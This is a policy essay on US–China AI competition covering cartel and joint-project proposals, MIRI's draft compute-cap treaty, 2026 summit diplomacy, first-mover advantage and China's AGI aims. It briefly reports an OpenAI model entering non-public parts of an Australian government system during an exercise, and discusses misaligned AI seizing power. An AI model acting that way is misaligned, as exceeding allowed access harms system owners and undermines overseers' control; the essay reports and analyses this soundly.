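An AI cartel would have to agree on which models were too dangerous to release, protect them from theft and restrict sales of the chips needed to copy them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has already suggested something similar. He said after the May summit in Beijing that the US and China would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

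A cartel is attractive because both governments fear terrorists and neither would have to fall behind the other to join. But AI is harder to contain than uranium. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can then copy them at almost no cost. Beijing would have to stop its companies from publishing their best models, even though publishing them has helped the companies win users abroad. Washington would be asking for this while denying those companies chips.

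A cartel would also protect its members better than it would protect everyone else. It could prevent a terrorist attack that might start a war, and it would reduce the number of developers who could lose control of a powerful system. But the United States and China could still race each other, and other countries would depend on two dominant powers instead of one.

### Joint development

Forethought has proposed that an international AGI project copy Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, so Comsat, the American member, began with about 61% of the votes. On important questions, it needed support from members with at least another 12.5%. The American share fell as more countries joined.

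The United States could have built satellites alone, but it gained investment, foreign customers and political goodwill by sharing control. Its partners got a service that few of them could have built themselves. In an AGI project on this model, American companies would supply most of the technology, and allies would contribute money and their parts of the chip supply chain in return for access and votes. The United States would remain the strongest member but would need the consent of some other members for major decisions.

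This would reassure Japan more than China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. If Beijing did the same, there could be two rival projects. Votes would also protect members only as long as the United States respected the results. An AGI project, unlike a satellite network, might help Washington overpower its partners, and most of the project's data centres would probably be on American soil.

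CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a more equal model. Each member state has one vote in its council, and richer members pay more. CERN also publishes its results, but publishing would be reckless for a project that might discover how to build a dangerous AI. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a body called MAGIC, whose members would share control of it, keep its research secret, and ban everyone else from developing advanced AI.

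The ban makes MAGIC much more ambitious than Intelsat. If it worked, no country would need to race, because it would have no competitors. But both the United States and China would have to join, and trust a shared organisation with the technology that each most fears the other will control. A mistake in MAGIC's laboratory could also harm the whole world.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. People could keep using existing safe AI, but developers would have to stop trying to make it much more capable.

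The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. Developers could carry out runs of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 20 times the ban's threshold, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

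To enforce this, governments would have to find the chips. Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would take about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so one hidden cluster of this size would be nearly useless for a banned run. A hundred such clusters could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 18 days if someone could link them efficiently.

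A fixed cap would become weaker as algorithms improved. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, three years from now a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could achieve what takes more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, and it allows the parties to lower the thresholds. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few people doing banned research than to count chips, because such research can require little equipment.

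The parties could respond to a dangerous project, even in a country that had not signed, by launching cyberattacks, seizing its chips or, if necessary, destroying its hardware with military force. This resembles MAIM, but the agreement would set out in advance what governments may not do, and inspectors would help to establish whether anyone had broken the rules. That would make mistaken attacks less likely, but bombing a nuclear power that had decided to cheat would still be dangerous.

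If the agreement held, no country could use a superintelligence to dominate the others or lose control of one. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they admit that the political will does not exist. They also warn that further advances in AI could make it less effective, so it may no longer work if governments wait for clearer evidence of danger.

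### Why a rival might agree

The strongest case for cooperation appeals to self-interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even the likely winner of a race would do better by avoiding it. A misaligned AI could seize power, someone could misuse an obedient one, or a rival could start a preventive war. They also describe two slower dangers. Rapid changes could disrupt one part of society after another until they can no longer recover. People could also keep handing decisions to AI systems to stay competitive until humans have little influence left, even if every system does what its owner wants.

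These dangers rest on different assumptions, so ruling out one does not rule out the others. An official who thinks engineers will easily control AI, for example, still has to worry about a Chinese attack. Several could also arise again after the first AGI, so a country that got through the race once would not necessarily be safe.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object to treating a rival's behaviour as fixed. If the United States races because it expects China to, its racing could itself help persuade China to race, while an offer to cooperate, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could persuade China to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think cooperation could deliver most of the benefits that racing promises, at much less risk. New medicines, for example, would be just as useful if they arrived without a race. Whether both governments would keep such an agreement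 depends on how much they value winning and what they can verify.

### Why they might refuse

An agreement can fail quickly if a party decides to break out of it. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to react. An AI agreement might leave them much less time. A government that seized 100,000 monitored H100s on its territory could pass MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about seven hours, but a run a thousand times larger would take about ten months. The time to respond would therefore depend on how much compute a dangerous AI required, which nobody knows.

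Unequal starting positions create a different problem. If both countries stopped today, the United States would keep its better models and larger stock of chips, so China would have reason to see the agreement as a way to preserve American superiority. China could ask for chips as compensation. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States should reject any "chips for safety" exchange, and considers a grand bargain to end AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. If the United States refused to provide chips, Beijing would have to accept its inferior position or hope that an agreement brought it enough safety to be worthwhile.

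Private companies develop AI in both countries, and they would not be parties to a treaty. Governments can still bind them through domestic law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to do. The Convention also lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. American chemical companies supported it, but they were not earning much from chemical weapons. An agreement to halt the most advanced AI would take away the product that OpenAI and Anthropic are building their plans on, so they would have much more reason to lobby against it or look for loopholes.

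American domestic politics could also block an agreement that both presidents wanted. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons in 1979 but asked the Senate to postpone its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the treaty never took effect. A president can avoid the Senate by making a less formal agreement, but the next president can abandon it just as easily, so Beijing could not be sure the agreement would outlast the next election.

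### Two lessons from nuclear arms control

The first serious attempt to control nuclear weapons failed partly because only the United States had them. In June 1946, the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, starting with uranium. It could inspect any country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working.

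Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, instead proposed that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons before working out the controls. Under Baruch's plan, Moscow would have had to open its territory and abandon its bomb programme while the United States kept its weapons for an unspecified time. After destroying them, Americans would still have known how to build more. The plan also threatened the Soviet veto when Western countries dominated the United Nations. The talks stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. A fairer offer might have failed too, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

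The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, had a much better start. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Each country also let the other's inspectors watch the gates of one of its missile factories.

Each government had something to trade, because the United States had begun deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983 in response to Soviet ones. Gorbachev wanted to reduce tension and military spending, and was willing to accept inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. A complete ban was also simpler to check than a limit, because even one missile was a violation. Most importantly, both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so either could still have retaliated if the other had hidden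 some missiles.

Today's situation has something in common with both cases. The United States and China each have advanced AI and control materials that the other needs, so they have more to trade than Truman and Stalin did. But they would be negotiating over a technology that may decide their relative power. Unless their nuclear deterrents stay secure, they would also have nothing as reassuring as a few thousand spare warheads. The 1987 treaty took six years to negotiate and lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

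### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official American–Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this was because the two governments had come to discuss different things. The Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Official engagement on AI safety then stopped for two years, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue*.

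Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended the freeze. In *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's state news agency Xinhua quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesperson announcing that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Bessent ranked the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements.

CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from another Washington think tank, was less positive, noting that Trump's own remarks suggested little discussion of AI beyond shared safety standards. The US trade representative said the leaders had not discussed chip controls. When CSIS published its analysis, the American government had not issued a statement to match China's. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, however, considered the start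 of new institutions one of the summit's profound but less noticed achievements.

### The September agreement

In September, the two governments included an AI dialogue in their trade talks for the first time, at a round in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement had the advantage that trade officials were already meeting regularly, but it also made it easier for either side to link AI safety to tariffs and chips, much as the Chinese delegation had tried to do in Geneva.

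Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, the American one from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. They are nearly identical, and each describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents.

The two governments' texts differ slightly. The White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using its name for all AI, and said that both leaders had agreed to the term. The Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue". The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote that it would take place "in November 2026". Neither text mentions a limit on what either country may build.

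The channel is closer to a promise to install a hotline than to the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Stan pointed out that the White House had not defined an incident (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and Berkowitz added that it was unclear what either country would have to tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). As late as 17 November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

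EconoTimes mentions a case that shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had obtained individual patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington might consider it too minor to report, while Beijing might take it for espionage. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack.

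The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because soldiers may be the first to notice an autonomous ship or aircraft behaving strangely. China's one-page statement gave few details.

Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Washington's stated position allows a hotline and perhaps common tests, but it rules out most of what MIRI or Hausenloy and colleagues want.

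### Did the November talks happen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for what China calls "strategic stability" between the countries. Xinhua did not mention a session of the AI dialogue.

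As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the promised November round took place or published any results from it. Officials may have met privately. The White House could also argue that the presidents' conversation counted as the next "exchange", since the September text did not specify who would take part. Before the summit, Bessent expected the talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. Only the second topic seems to have led to any result.

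Bessent announced that result on American television the day after the summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". But he also made a much narrower commitment, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The narrower commitment might allow an AI to choose the targets for a swarm of drones in an operation that a general had approved, which the broader one would forbid.

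Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. It says that Xi called for human control, which could cover military AI but could equally refer to civilian systems, and it does not say that both presidents accepted this. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. Until one of them publishes a text, the main evidence for the agreement is Bessent's description.

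Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he spoke against global AI rules at the same summit. These positions are compatible if the guardrails are a few bilateral promises, but they would be hard to reconcile if the guardrails included inspections or a body that could stop an American training run.

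The diplomacy has so far depended heavily on the two presidents. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes Trump as telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Their next meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

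## Would the first country to build AGI gain a lasting advantage?

The larger and longer-lasting the advantage from building AGI first, the more reason a government has to race and the more reason its rivals have to attack it. If the advantage faded within a year or two, a country could accept coming second. Much of the disagreement between supporters of competition, balance and cooperation comes from different views on whether the advantage would last.

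### How a lead of months could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". He thought one project might gain one if its AI became superintelligent so quickly that no competitor was close behind.

The argument that the first country would gain a lasting advantage starts with an intelligence explosion. By the time a rival a few months behind has automated its own AI research, the leader has far more capable AI, which it can use to design weapons, break into the rival's computers or make its own economy grow faster.

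In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to bring a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade, including hacking that could cripple an enemy's forces, swarms of autonomous drones and perhaps an impenetrable missile defence. He thought economic growth might reach tens of percent a year as robots took over physical work.

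The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), draws on estimates that recent progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling compute about every six months, and that automating the research might make this progress three to six times faster. The illustrative table below assumes a fourfold speed-up and shows how many times better the leader's software is than that of a follower who starts six months behind.

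| Assumption | Now | In six months | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries' software keeps doubling every six months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The leader automates its research now and the follower six months later, and each then improves four times faster | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| The same, but each country's research speed doubles again every six months after it automates | 2 | 16 | 256 |
| Nobody automates, and the follower halves its delay every six months by copying | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

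Without copying, the follower is where the leader was six months earlier, so the leader's advantage equals whatever it has gained in the past six months. That advantage can grow from 2 to 256 while the lead stays at six months. But if the leader's progress stopped, the follower would catch up six months later. A huge advantage that lasts half a year is therefore decisive only if the leader can use it to do something its rival can't later undo.

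Software that is 256 times better would not give the leading country 256 times as much military power, because the country would still need time to build whatever its AI designed.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might come to dominate without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would act as extra workers and produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought represents this as

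*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*),

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly size feeds growth. An economy twice as big grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, and *k* is 5% a year. After five years their outputs are 4 and 1.33, so the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller one. After eight years it is six times the size. The formula gives the larger country infinite output after ten years, so in reality something would have to slow it down before then.

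Trade makes it harder for a single country to gain a lasting lead. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries had the same technology and traded with each other, they would outgrow it, so a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of pulling ahead. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because a rise comparable to Britain's during the industrial revolution would take it to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

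The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that other countries could catch up by copying the leader. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had spent decades developing. Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. A German manufacturer might use American AI to learn how to build better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales.

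Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. The most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might try the same. Forethought also considers a more distant possibility, in which a dominant country makes its position permanent by claiming most of the resources in space, including the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

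Sytsma models a similar contest between two economies. The follower can catch up by copying. But the leader's better AI may spread through its economy faster, experience with it may improve the next version, and the extra income can pay for more data centres. In simulations with a six-month head start and quick investment, the follower caught up about 20% of the time. In another 27%, the gap persisted or widened slowly. In the remaining 53%, the leader was at least 100 times as rich within 20 years.

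Sytsma drew the model's settings evenly from wide ranges, so these percentages are not forecasts. The setting that determines whether a technological lead reinforces itself ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, which means that roughly five of every eight simulations started with a positive value. The model also assumes that AI can completely replace human workers and stays under control.

In 96% of the simulations where the leader became extremely dominant, with a hundredfold gap over the follower, its technological lead helped it advance even faster, as it would in an intelligence explosion. In most of the others, the gap grew that large because the leader kept spending its extra income on hardware. Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, and the follower did much better if it responded early. Ten years is also long enough for a follower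 to take actions the model leaves out, such as forming an alliance or going to war.

### Turning AGI into power

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security points out that AGI adds to a country's power only if the country can use it to perform particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which sometimes won't be possible. Stokes describes five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China, and expects all of them to have limits.

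Economic growth is the most obvious of the five, though production can slow it down. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Somebody still has to set up the production lines, and the armed forces have to reorganise to use the drones. Both involve thousands of decisions by people who want different things and don't share everything they know. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefit will go to whichever country makes its defence industry much more efficient, which may depend more on its government and society than on its AI.

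AGI could also give a country influence over what people elsewhere see and believe. If most of the world relied on American AI for news and advice, the US government might be able to shape opinion on a larger scale than any propaganda ministry has. Rivals could block American AI, as China already blocks many foreign websites. Fearon doubts that AI could persuade large majorities to adopt its owner's view, and thinks it more likely to leave people divided and distrustful of everyone.

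New military capabilities are the mechanism that worries governments most, and the one on which nuclear weapons place the firmest limit.

The last two mechanisms, loss of control and political upheaval, could weaken the country that gets AGI first. That country would be the first to deploy systems it might be unable to correct, although it might also stop them before they did lasting damage, as OpenAI did in July. If AGI put millions of people out of work, the unrest could leave the government with little attention or money for rivalry abroad. The government could reduce this danger by sharing the gains from AGI, and Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society.

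Like Mazarr, Stokes thinks there may be no single decisive moment. If American AI were better at research and Chinese AI better at running factories, there might be no agreed winner whose advantage could last.

### Wonder weapons and nuclear deterrence

A single invention might matter more than years of faster economic growth. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed five hard national security problems that AGI could create. The first was that whoever got AGI first might suddenly acquire "decisive wonder weapons". No government can prepare properly for a weapon that nobody has thought of, or be sure that its rival won't find one.

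The atomic bomb is the closest historical case. The United States was the only country to have it from 1945 to 1949, and during those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The Americans had few bombs at first and did not want to start another war. A government with an AI-designed weapon might be able to produce it quickly in large numbers, but it would still have to be willing to use it.

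A wonder weapon would let its owner dominate a nuclear power only if it could destroy nearly all of that country's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to do either.

A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole attack. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would destroy all of them only 37% of the time. The defender can lower those odds by using decoys or by moving its launchers to randomly chosen places, which no AI can predict. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal, out of reach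 of enemy navies.

Hacking may not get around these problems, because the defender can physically disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. An attacker who did cut communications would probably gain only a temporary advantage, since it would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

A missile shield would have to cope with large numbers of decoys and hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. Even if it did, a rival could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence. A desperate government might even smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash generals or national leaders, but he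 thinks that in that case nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on an online forum, takes the opposite view. It predicts that the technological gap between countries may become so large that one can disable the others' armed forces, including their nuclear weapons, with minimal retaliation, but it doesn't explain how. Fearon is more convincing because he explains what the attacker would have to do and how the defender could respond.

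The weak point of this argument is that some countermeasures take a long time. A country can disconnect a computer or put out decoys fairly quickly, but a new class of submarine takes many years to build. Fearon says the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation, and he thinks shorter timelines could be more destabilising because they make panicked responses more likely. If an intelligence explosion took a year, the defender might not finish its countermeasures in time. But the attacker would also need time to build and install many sensors and missiles, and the defender could start preparing before AGI arrived.

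Countermeasures have their own risks. For example, missiles that need no contact with their commanders after launch are harder to hack, but they also can't be recalled.

If Fearon is right, the first country to build AGI could still gain a great deal. Nuclear weapons protect a state from conquest, but they don't guarantee it influence, wealth or control of every piece of disputed land. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks AGI might similarly help its first users take or hold marginal territory. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would be much more exposed.

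### How far behind is China?

China's leading models are roughly four to eight months behind America's, according to the best available measurements. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Estimates of how far a particular model trails the frontier depend heavily on the tests used. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. On three public mathematics tests, DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97%, almost as high as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private programming test built by CAISI, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

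Private tests are better evidence of how models compare, because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. Tests that are too easy also hide differences, since two very different models can both score close to 100%. The 2.7% gap that Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported from Stanford's 2026 AI Index therefore calls for caution, since a small difference in scores can represent many months of work.

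In June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier, and as good at hacking as one from four months earlier.

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July, and some people concluded that China had caught up with the United States. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that K3 outscored every American model except the two newest in one independent ranking. It also quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

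Government testers found a much larger difference in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American institutes, asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. These tests covered only hacking, so they don't refute Fedasiuk's broader claim, but they show that Kimi K3 had not caught up in a skill with obvious military uses.

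In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind overall, which was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". As the illustrative table shows, a lead can stay at six months, or even get shorter, while the gap between the two countries' AI capabilities keeps growing.

The gap has stayed fairly steady for three years, which is evidence against the idea that any lead in AI automatically grows. It is weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most AI research, because that has only begun. Tests of public models also don't cover anything that a company has built but not released.

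### How followers catch up

Rivals start learning from a breakthrough as soon as the leader announces it. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI published a graph showing that o1 did better when it used more computing power for reasoning, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, spread AI further. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, written for Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared the best open models with the best closed ones. They found that open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, slightly more than the three months they had found in October 2025. A country with no leading AI company can therefore get a model that would have been the world's best a few months earlier.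 It still needs chips to run many copies, and it can't learn how to train the next model from the weights alone.

Companies can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot did this to some extent with Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's poor results in hacking. American companies put safeguards on their public models, so there may be few good answers about hacking to copy. If so, distillation helps a follower most with the skills that the leader offers in its public models.

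Espionage is harder to assess. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports accusations of intellectual property theft against China and threats from the Trump administration, but accusations don't show how many months theft has saved China. Arnold argues that lax security makes American companies easy to spy on, so it is at least plausible that theft helps. Stokes expects either country's lead to be vulnerable, and recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

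A leader could close some of these routes. It could keep its best models secret so that rivals couldn't copy their answers. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds that automated research would be harder to spy on, because no human employees would know the important secrets and it might be easier to prevent AI systems from leaking them. The leader's AI might also be better at keeping out hackers. The leads of the late 2020s may therefore not fade as quickly as those of 2023 to 2026, when companies usually sold access to their best models soon after building them.

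However, a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up the income it would use to buy more chips, unless the model earns as much in some other way. The commenter's argument also assumes that the AI systems doing the research are trustworthy, which the July break-in gives some reason to doubt.

### What evidence would settle the question?

The follower's delay will be most informative once one country has automated most of its AI research and the other has not. If the delay then grows from six months to a year or more, the leader is pulling away. If it stays at six months while progress becomes several times faster, the leader's advantage is still growing because six months covers more progress, though this may last only as long as the acceleration does. If the delay shrinks despite automation, that would be strong evidence that copying narrows the gap faster than automated research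 widens it.

Sytsma recommends tracking the feedback by measuring how fast AI spreads through an economy, how much of the proceeds go into hardware, and how much a model improves because people use it. A lasting advantage would become more likely if all three rose in the leading country and lagged in its rival. It would become less likely if other countries' factories gained as much from American AI as American factories did, or if better models stopped producing better research.

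A reliable way to track submarines across whole oceans would weaken Fearon's case, especially if nuclear powers failed to develop countermeasures within a few years. Successful countermeasures would strengthen it. Governments would probably keep any such advances secret for as long as they could, so the first sign outsiders see might be a change in where a country hides its missiles.

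## Is there a race, and do incentives force one?

People who worry about AI safety often argue that the United States must slow down but can't, because it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* after noticing that many people who defended American strategy this way admitted they weren't experts on China. The argument works only if China is already racing, or has incentives so strong that it would race whatever the United States did.

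### What China wants from AI

China's government was probably not racing in 2025, if racing means letting the wish to get AGI first drive most decisions about advanced AI. The Wire China argued that September that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. They saw current methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and mainly wanted AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers were still not aiming for AGI.

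Chinese companies also have much less computing power than American ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for this year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese developers are trying to build world-class models too, but they compete more on making AI cheap to run, getting people to use it and putting it into machines. This is partly government policy and partly a response to having fewer chips.

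The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) disagrees. It traces AGI through local programmes in Beijing and elsewhere since 2020, and finds AGI-linked targets in the national "AI+" plan of August 2025. On this reading, the Chinese government wants both breakthroughs and widespread use, and expects each to support the other. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the specialists Thompson interviewed, cites the same plan as evidence that Xi Jinping sees AI mainly as a way to improve other industries. "AI+" stands for combinations such as AI plus manufacturing and AI plus scientific research.

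China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, doesn't clearly support either side. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a passage telling officials to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The passage also promotes robots, swarms of AI systems and models for particular industries. The inclusion of AGI suggests that the government doesn't consider it a fantasy, but the wording would probably have been stronger if the government had staked its future on AGI.

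Several Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. A leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026 shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was clearly committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as a goal, and that other companies have discussed self-improving AI on earnings calls. He thinks these companies see themselves as fast followers, who can let the Americans solve the hard problems of alignment and security and then use their solutions. A fast follower has less to copy if the leader slows down, so an American slowdown might slow these companies too, at least until they caught up.

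China may also be heading for AGI by a different route. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) describes a nationwide move towards AI that learns through robots, drones and vehicles. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly from contact with the physical world, whereas Americans are more likely to expect a sudden explosion in software. Each country expects progress to come from what it already has, which is chips in America and robotics factories in China. Qian worries that this makes it harder for each to recognise what the other is building.

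Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) examines China's intentions through four lenses and concludes that the truth is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide Chinese AI development as it does Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. This conclusion fits the evidence better than a simple yes or no, because Chinese advisers, planners and company founders want different things.

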